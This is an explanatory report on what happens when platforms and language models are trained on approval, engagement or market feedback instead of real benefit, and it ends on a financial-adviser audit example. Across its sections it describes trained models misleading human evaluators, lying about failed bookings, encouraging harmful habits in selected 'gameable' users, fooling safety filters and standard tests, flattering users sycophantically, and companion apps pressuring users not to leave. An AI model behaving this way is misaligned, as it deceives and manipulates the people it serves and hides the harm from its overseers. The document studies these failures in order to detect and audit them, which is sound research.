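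Until she sued, K.G.M. would presumably have looked like an excellent customer in the companies' engagement figures. The verdict is evidence that heavy, loyal use can coexist with serious harm, and that a jury can attribute some of that harm to design. It doesn't show how common such harm is, because hers was a test case among thousands of lawsuits, not a random sample of users. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and a "substantial factor" can be one cause among several. Meta says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app." Judge Kuhl wasn't necessarily saying that she would have reached the same verdict, because "substantial evidence" only means enough for a reasonable jury to rely on.

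Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7 and YouTube on July 13, and both will present their arguments in later filings, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The appeals may well depend on platforms' legal protection over users' posts and on free speech. A win on those grounds would not show that the companies' designs were harmless.

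Other cases have had mixed results. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a $375 million penalty, which Meta also plans to challenge. A second Los Angeles test case ended in settlements. Meta settled in October during jury selection (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2 (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*). Later that month, a California appeals court declined to revive related claims by four school districts (Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

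### How the platforms can reply

The platforms' defenders are right that the average effects are small. Four percentiles of well-being is less than most people would expect from the news coverage. But an average gain of 0.09 standard deviations could mean that everyone gained a little from leaving Facebook, or that one user in ten gained 0.9 standard deviations and the rest gained nothing. People in these experiments also left while their friends stayed, so the harm of being left out reduced any benefit they felt. If that harm is similar to what the college students reported, a whole school that left together might gain considerably more.

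The case against engagement doesn't depend only on what people say they want. Facebook users who had spent a month away used it less when they were free to return, and phone users who could set limits chose ones that reduced their use. These choices are also revealed preferences, and they conflict with the preferences implied by hours spent scrolling. This evidence helps answer another objection, that stated preferences are unreliable. People say they want less outrage and then click on it, so clicks may be a more accurate measure of what they want. Milli's third feed shows that stated preferences do have faults too.

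Besides counting clicks, YouTube asks viewers to rate videos they have watched and uses the answers to predict what others will value. Companies also run long-term holdouts, in which a small random group of users keeps the old version of a product for months so that slow effects have time to appear. In 2022, Facebook's analysts described a long test in which sending fewer notifications reduced use at first, but after about a year use had recovered and ended up higher.

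Holdouts improve on short tests, but those that measure only use will miss a collective trap. People in the holdout group still have friends on the new version, so a change that makes it lonelier to be off the platform can raise retention in both groups, and the company will record a success. A change that strengthens users' habits will also look good, however long the test runs.

Surveys can detect some of what holdouts miss, but they help users only if the company acts on them. In 2020, the New York Times reported that Facebook had asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, trained a model to predict their answers, and used it to demote posts they would probably call bad. Users saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that left more of those posts in the feed and didn't reduce visits.

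## Training language models on user and market feedback

Unlike Facebook's ranking system, which could only choose among posts people had already written, a language model writes its own replies. Training it on feedback can therefore produce ways of pleasing people that its developers never thought of.

To find out whether this happens, researchers train a model on a feedback signal and measure the real benefit with a test not used in training. For the tutoring assistants, they could train on the stars pupils give after each lesson, then have the pupils do a page of fractions without help. If stars and test results rise together, the training has improved the teaching. If stars rise while test results stay flat or fall, the model is earning stars some other way. As in the laboratory markets, researchers choose tasks with known right answers. Many use a second language model to play the users,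 which is cheap and allows experiments that would be wrong to run on real people.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts Sharma and colleagues' analysis of preference data from Anthropic. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training on a model of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which this bias in the data changes the behaviour of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

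### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested finished models on human evaluators. In one task, a small model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more when they were right. The researchers took the correct answers from earlier readers with no time limit and checked each program with about 34 automatic tests.

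Training used cheaper stand-ins for human judgement. For the reading task, one reward model (a model that predicts people's scores) was trained on judgements of similar arguments, and another on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For the programming task, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests each.

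| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58%, but evaluators easily found the fault only in the original's.

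As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did get better at the tasks, and they misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

Later work has weakened the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The reward model scored arguments without the passage they were about. The model in training received only the opening of the passage, which in roughly 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly but could still learn to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model and changed the prompts, accuracy rose to about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing,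 and the gaming disappeared.

They repeated only one of the three experiments, without human evaluators. The programming experiment had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short. The original team replied that they withheld the passage deliberately, because a hurried human judge can't check a long document either. That is a fair description of many real judges, but it limits the finding to graders that can't check the answer. When the grader could check, training produced correct answers rather than persuasion.

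### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Hired evaluators at least try to judge whether an answer is right. Users rate whatever they like, and their thumbs-up costs the company nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains on it. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users. Each round of training went like this:

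1. The model held thousands of conversations, and a simulated user scored each reply from 1 to 10.
2. The highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down.
3. Training made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.
4. The updated model began the next round.

The researchers wrote about 130,000 conversation openings, with the help of another model, for four kinds of situation.

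| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to keep | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Hearing that a booking had succeeded, although the booking tool always failed | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Replies that came after a good experience with something risky | To play down the risks so that more users tried it |
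| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Harmful behaviour also increased in models from Google's Gemma family, including one more than three times as large.

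The experiment used situations designed to reward gaming user feedback. In real life, booking tools usually work, and few people who take up gambling reliably enjoy it. The experiment therefore can't show how often such behaviour would arise in a commercial product, but it shows that prior safety training didn't prevent the behaviour once users rewarded it.

### Singling out a few users

Assuming that everyone wants bad advice is especially unrealistic in therapy, so Williams and colleagues divided therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave high scores to harmful encouragement, while the others preferred honest help. The model received a short profile describing each user as easily convinced or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly.

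The model also learned to target users from a less obvious clue. In another version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to give harmful encouragement to users who liked red. When the openings were identical, it had to tell users apart during the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

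Shrinking the group of users whose feedback could be gamed barely changed how often the model harmed them. In a blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of such users matters more than their share. A model can similarly learn about Paris even if very little of its training data concerns Paris. If such users made up only 2% of a service with 100 million users, there would still be two million of them.

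Average ratings can almost completely hide the harm when an assistant learns to exploit a small group of users. Suppose 98 of every 100 users rate an assistant 8 out of 10 both before and after training. The other two rate it 4 when it discourages their gambling and 9 once it starts encouraging them. The average rises from 7.92 to 8.02, which looks like a slight improvement. Looking at individual ratings doesn't help either, because the users it harms now give the highest ratings. A reviewer who reads 20 conversations at random has about a two-in-three chance of seeing none from these users.

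Feedback from hired raters is safer in one respect. The model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

### Why the tests and fixes failed

Standard tests largely missed the change. Training had little effect on the models' scores for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of therapy users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training. The test questions contained no sign that the user was gameable, so the model had no cue to misbehave. A reader of the blog post suggested including each user's stored profile in the tests. The researchers thought this would be affordable and would catch some of the harm, but probably not all of it.

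*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) reports a similar blind spot in experiments on open models and points to another in a much larger model. The larger model's reasoning showed signs of flattering its grader in 27% of training episodes, yet on many of its developer's standard evaluations it appeared as well aligned as it had before the training.

Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. The first mixed in examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the fix had worked.

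The second fix used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of them, but the trained model kept getting worse until the filter was rejecting nearly everything. Among the conversations that passed, the slightly more encouraging ones still got higher scores, and the model seems to have taken that pattern further than any of its training examples.

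In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter let these replies through even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the failed bookings and that hiding an error was deception.

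Searching the model's written reasoning for admissions of bad intent would usually have failed, because the model almost always presented harmful advice there as good for the user. In one test, the user's profile said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill him. The model reasoned that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer.

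### Asking customers after they know the outcome

Users often rate promises highly because they haven't yet seen the results, so one possible remedy is to collect ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant. The assistant was given the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing scored 0 for true utility, and one who bought a product without the feature she needed scored −1. Otherwise, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television was $1,000 scored 0.67.

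When simulated customers gave ratings right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell. In one case, the customer required an 8K picture, and the assistant said two of the three televisions had it when none did.

The researchers then changed when the rating happened. The simulated customer first decided what to buy, another language model worked out whether the purchase met her needs, and only then did she rate the assistant. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

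| When customers rated the assistant | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a large model simulated the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After the assistant's own, smaller model simulated it | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Liang and colleagues also had 200 people try two versions of a newer assistant. At the end of the conversation, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight version 3.69. A company looking at these scores would have seen no real difference. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the scores were 2.65 and 3.71. Regret rates were 64% and 23%. The participants were shopping to meet assigned requirements rather than for themselves.

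Immediate ratings still rose and fell with true utility for the hindsight version, but showed no significant link to it for the version trained on those ratings. Training on the ratings had apparently made them much less informative, as Goodhart's law predicts.

This training also affected behaviour outside shopping. Accuracy on a test of recognizing invented answers fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate ratings, but was 58% after hindsight training. Unlike the therapy model's behaviour, this assistant's dishonesty wasn't confined to a small group of users, which may be why a general test could detect it.

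### When the simulated outcome is wrong

The smaller simulator made more mistakes, but training with it still worked fairly well. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the simulator not having access to the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making a false promise. Lying would be rewarded again if the simulator used the conversation and treated the claim about 8K as true.

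Independence doesn't make every error harmless, though. If the simulator wrongly predicts that nobody minds a noisy refrigerator, the assistant could learn to recommend noisy refrigerators while describing them accurately. It wouldn't be deceiving anyone, but it would be serving the simulated customer's preferences instead of the real customer's.

Some harms never appear in hindsight because the customer didn't act. Participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. The booking model that talked people out of their trips could therefore have done well under this method, because people who stayed home wouldn't find out that they would have enjoyed New York.

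The simulation also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and *R* is the gap between the best and worst possible result in one period. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* periods can misjudge the difference between two assistants by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the largest difference between two assistants is 10. Looking 10 periods ahead could leave an error of up to 3.1, while looking 50 ahead lowers that limit to 0.05. A simulation for a shopping assistant only needs to run until the television arrives, but one for tutoring would have to run until the pupil takes a test without help. The researchers acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

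### Competing for sales, votes and attention

In the studies so far, the person to please was the one talking to the model. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real politicians and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, 20 simulated people with different biographies compared two messages, and training reinforced the one most of them preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

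Another language model then checked the messages against the original product description, biography or article. The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain, in points | Misrepresentation or disinformation | Other harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | – |
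| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% | – |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populism: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populism: 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging harm: 1.6% → 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging harm: 1.0% → 1.4% |

The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful. One pitch said a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A post about a bombing reported 80 deaths when the article said at least 78.

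The paper's headline figures pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation. This makes the trade-off look neater than it was, because the two numbers in each pair come from different training runs. The percentages are also relative, so the 14% rise in deceptive marketing is a change from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more deceptive pitches per 1,000.

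Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The test set had 1,024 products, so if the model wrote one pitch for each, the number with misrepresentations rose from about 23 to 27. El and Zou ran the check three times, which reduces errors by the checking model but not the random variation from training the model and generating the pitches only once. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to attribute to chance, though Llama's disinformation decreased.

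The detected falsehoods can't explain most of the extra sales either. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, that would account for only about 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing or vague praise that the check didn't flag. The sales experiment therefore shows that training made pitches more persuasive, but it is only weak evidence that lying caused the increase in sales.

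Calling these gains "sales" also overstates them, because the simulated audience never bought or used a product. A simulated shopper who reads that a phone case is silicone can't discover that it is plastic, return it and leave a one-star review. El and Zou point out that real users can check claims against outside knowledge and punish invented ones, which might reduce the problem. They also warn that a simulated audience may prefer writing that resembles its own.

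Human participants also judged one of the trained models, a Llama model. Shown pairs of product descriptions, they preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the share the simulated audience had predicted. This is good evidence that the persuasion works on people. It is weaker evidence about purchases, since participants only reported which description would make them more likely to buy.

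Market share would be a noisy training signal even if customers could detect every mistake. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which ten users chose among seven existing AI models to answer factual questions. Users learned whether each answer was correct and cared about nothing else, so flattery couldn't help. In the second half of the simulation, users sent 58% of their questions to the most accurate model if it had been available from the start, but only 36% if it had just arrived. Training on market share would therefore have rewarded the same model very differently depending on when it entered the market.

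### From simulated users to real ones

People judged the finished models in three of the four training studies, and in each case their reactions broadly matched what the training had aimed for. None of the four studies trained a model on real customers' purchases or return visits. The closest was the reading experiment that used ChatbotArena, because its reward model had learned from real users' choices, but Chandna and colleagues couldn't reproduce that experiment's result after correcting the setup. The evidence that such models can win people over is therefore stronger than the evidence that ordinary customers' feedback would teach them to do it dishonestly.

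Real feedback could lead to more gaming than these experiments found, or less. Customers can complain, compare notes and ask for refunds, none of which the simulated shoppers could do. But a company can also collect far more conversations than any of these experiments used, and it may know a great deal about each customer, which the therapy model needed to single people out. The models in these experiments were also small and much less capable than the best models of late 2026, so neither their success at persuasion nor their failure to find honest ways of earning approval may carry over to current systems.

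Williams and colleagues note that some companies already deploy a chatbot, collect users' reactions and retrain it. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update is consistent with their results. Repeating their experiment with real users would mean repeatedly releasing the model and retraining it on people's reactions. They decided against this because of the cost, and because it might well be unethical in conversations about drugs, theft and violence.

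## User approval of AI assistants compared with harm

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The company had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was close to what Williams and colleagues had ruled out, though OpenAI did not do it as an experiment. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got past the company's checks.

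The model generally did well on the standard tests of its abilities and behaviour. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results than to the staff's concerns and launched the update, a decision it described a week later as "the wrong call."

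OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it measured the same kind of rating that the training had rewarded. The expert testers had separate evidence, but it was only an impression, and a company that stopped a launch over every such impression would launch very little.

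User feedback, one of the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend, also helped reveal the problem. But this flattery was blatant, and an update only slightly more flattering than the old version might still be in use.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

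### Advice that takes the user's side

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much the flattery harmed anyone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both approval and one kind of harm in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and found that on average the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

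When asked for general advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. This seems to mean 48 percentage points, for a rate of about 87%, because the paper labels each model's result as a difference from the human 39%. If it means a ratio, the models' rate would be about 58%. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where the forum's readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of a set of problematic actions, such as lying about when one had sent some documents.

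These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. A typical model gave 885 such replies to the 3,027 advice questions, so it clearly endorsed the action in less than a third of cases.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own in an eight-turn chat with a model that did one or the other. The table shows how the flattered group's answers differed from the criticized group's.

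| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering model more, and in both the live chat and the first experiment they said they were 13% more likely to return to it. A developer choosing between the two models on ratings and expected retention would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologize.

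Making the reply sound colder didn't weaken its effect on people's judgement of the quarrel. Participants trusted the adviser more when told it was a human rather than an AI, but they were no more swayed by it. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, yet participants often described the model as "objective" or "fair."

The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. It is therefore unclear whether flattery made people less willing to apologize than they would have been without advice, or criticism made them more willing. No one established who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined quarrels are better in this respect because Reddit voters had judged who was at fault, although those voters have their own biases.

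People also gave all their answers right after getting the advice. Someone who skipped an apology and lost a friend might think less of the model a month later.

### Signs of harm in conversations with Claude

Records of real conversations sometimes show what users did next and how they felt about it. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Automated tools read the conversations and summarized them in groups, so no researcher saw an individual user's messages.

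A transcript rarely reveals a person's deepest values or what happened after she closed the window. The researchers therefore measured *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really her own, or acting against her values. It takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion potential:** Claude could give the user a false picture of the world, for example by confirming that her neighbours are spying on her.
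- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user leaves moral judgements to Claude, such as whether her husband is a bad person.
- **Action distortion potential:** the user leaves decisions or actions that depend on her values to Claude, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

One Claude model discarded conversations where none of this was likely, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe." Anthropic's summary of the research gives these approximate rates:

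| Form | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The risk also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

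Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. More often, users brought a suspicion or a theory, Claude confirmed it emphatically, and they built on it. Users also asked outright for verdicts and scripts, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?"

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of it. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

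### Approval before and after regret

To compare these risks with user approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up, and the rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three forms of disempowerment.

Part of the gap may come from timing. Over those months, the thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% to 83.6%, and disempowerment potential also became more common. A disproportionate share of the risky conversations therefore comes from months when overall approval was higher. But no month's rate exceeded 83.7%, so timing can account for at most about four percentage points of the gap. The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area. Repeating the comparison within each month would show how much of the gap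 remains. A company that tracked only approval would have seen improvement over the year and missed the rise in disempowerment potential.

User approval of AI assistants fell well below the baseline when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. It stayed above the baseline when users had adopted false beliefs. Most of those users still held the beliefs and showed no regret.

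This contrast comes partly from the method. Expressions of regret were one of the main signs of a harmful action, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief, by contrast, included thanking Claude for opening one's eyes. The result for value judgements is also shaky, because the researchers found no real example to test that classifier on, and it detected no cases in the 1.5 million conversations.

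Later feedback can correct for harmful advice only when users discover the harm. Suppose an assistant writes disastrous messages for 100 people to send to their partners, and wrongly tells another 100 people that a colleague is plotting against them. At first, 90 people in each group approve. After a month, 80% of those who approved of the messages have seen the result and changed their minds, but only 10% of those who approved of the warning have learned it was false and changed theirs. Approval is now 18 in the first group and 81 in the second. Training on the immediate ratings would reward both kinds of advice equally, while training on the later ratings would discourage the messages but still reward the false warnings.

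Waiting may not help if the belief affects how the person interprets later events. An employee who thinks a colleague is plotting against her may treat him coldly. If he becomes cold in return, his behavior can look like proof, and her approval of the assistant could rise.

OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should reduce advice people come to regret, but it won't catch errors they never discover. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, later ratings worked well because the researchers told buyers whether the product met their needs. A delayed survey used as an audit would also have to give people that kind of information, since they may not learn it over time.

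### When people want to be told what to do

Users may also approve of these conversations because they got what they wanted and would still want it if fully informed. People often have good reasons to let someone else decide, or to seek comfort rather than a second opinion. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting desire to defer. They also point out that a visit to a doctor has disempowerment potential, because the doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it.

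Their test of a preference model, the kind of reward model Anthropic uses in training, somewhat supports this reading. With a model's help, they wrote 360 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and another model marked the disempowering ones. The researchers then used the preference model to select the best reply from larger and larger samples. As the samples grew, the share of selected replies that were disempowering should have risen if the preference model scored such replies higher than others, and fallen if it scored them lower.

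The share hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it didn't reliably select against disempowering replies. It also didn't show the strong preference for them that the raw ratings might suggest.

Some of the replies marked as disempowering look like good advice. In one conversation, a tired user with a report due at five hasn't eaten by one o'clock and asks the assistant to "just decide for me." The reply marked as disempowering tells the user to eat something, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other reply also suggests eating and then going back to the report, but adds that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.84 and the second −0.14. Many hungry people would also prefer the first reply, and knowing exactly how the assistant had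 answered them wouldn't change their minds, so by that test it is genuine service.

These examples come from invented conversations, so they don't show how much of the approval in the real conversations was deserved. The excuse is also much stronger for some forms than for others. A parent dealing with a toddler's tantrum may reasonably want to be told what to do, but few people who ask whether the government is following them would want to hear yes if they knew it was false.

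Ratings may also be unrepresentative because users probably leave them more often when a conversation was especially good or bad. Rating a conversation shares all of it with Anthropic. Someone pleased to have their suspicions confirmed may not mind that, but someone embarrassed by the result may prefer not to leave a rating. Ratings can therefore make risky conversations look more popular than they are among users in general.

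The classifier also makes mistakes. On 50 conversations labelled by a person, it matched the person's severity rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level error can matter because the comparison with approval counts moderate cases but not mild ones. Mild reality distortion potential is about four times as common as moderate. If the classifier rated one in ten mild cases as moderate, those cases would make up roughly two-fifths of the moderate group. Some of the extra approval may therefore have gone to conversations in which Claude was only a little too agreeable.

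### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Users show what they want more clearly when they say they are leaving. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner. They earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond to a goodbye.

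The audit covered 200 short conversations with each app, with GPT-4o writing the user's side. Each ended with a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these farewells used emotional pressure to keep the user there, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. The audit doesn't show that anybody designed the replies for this purpose. They could have come from training on users' reactions or from imitating romantic fiction.

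The researchers then had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative lines based on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these lines and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

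| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.6 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 0.9 | 42 seconds | 70 |

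All five manipulative lines kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, matches the number of messages, while time rose about sixfold. About 75% of those who wrote back after a manipulative line repeated that they were leaving. One told a companion that had claimed to exist only for its user, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol." People stayed out of curiosity, annoyance or, in many cases, politeness, and enjoyment didn't explain the increases.

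An engagement log would record that message as a success. The error is unusually easy to see because the user said they wanted to leave, whereas someone who scrolls through social media for another minute hasn't said she wanted to stop.

The harm in any one case is small, since a minute and a half is not much to lose and some people may have been glad to hear the "one more thing." The figures for leaving the app also measure only the intentions of people who imagined using it. The ordinary farewell used for comparison was a curt "Okay. That's all for now," which may itself have made some people want to leave, hiding a small increase caused by the milder lines.

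Still, the teaser was the most effective line and also did the least to make people want to leave the app. A company that tested all five lines and kept whatever increased time on the app without losing customers would drop the arm-grabbing and the neediness but keep the teaser. Participants rated the teaser as more manipulative than the ordinary farewell, but not enough to put them off the app. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, adds that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat if they suspect manipulation. That gives a company reason either to stop using the teaser or to make it sound more natural.

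## Audit methods that could separate service from gaming

A company that kept the teaser would find nothing wrong in its own figures. To notice the problem, it would need an audit, meaning a check that uses evidence missing from its ordinary feedback. The many ways to run an audit are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose an AI financial adviser has 500,000 clients who each pay $15 a month. It averages 4.8 stars, and 92% of clients renew each year. It answers questions about debt and savings, recommends investment funds, and sends a monthly chart of how the client's money has grown. It may have made its clients better off, or it may be steering them into a fund that charges 1.2% a year and pays the adviser a commission, when a nearly identical fund charges 0.1%. On $50,000 the difference is $550 in the first year, which is easy to overlook while markets are rising. If the investments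 earn 6% a year before fees, the client's chart rises the whole time, but after 20 years she has about $128,000 instead of $157,000.

### Questions with settled answers

An auditor can pose as a client and ask questions that experts agree on how to answer, as researchers did with garages and dentists. Suppose the test client has $20,000 in a savings account that pays 3%, owes $8,000 on a credit card at 22%, and asks which fund to buy. She should first pay off the card from her savings, which would save her about $1,520 a year. An adviser that earns commission on funds has a reason not to tell her this.

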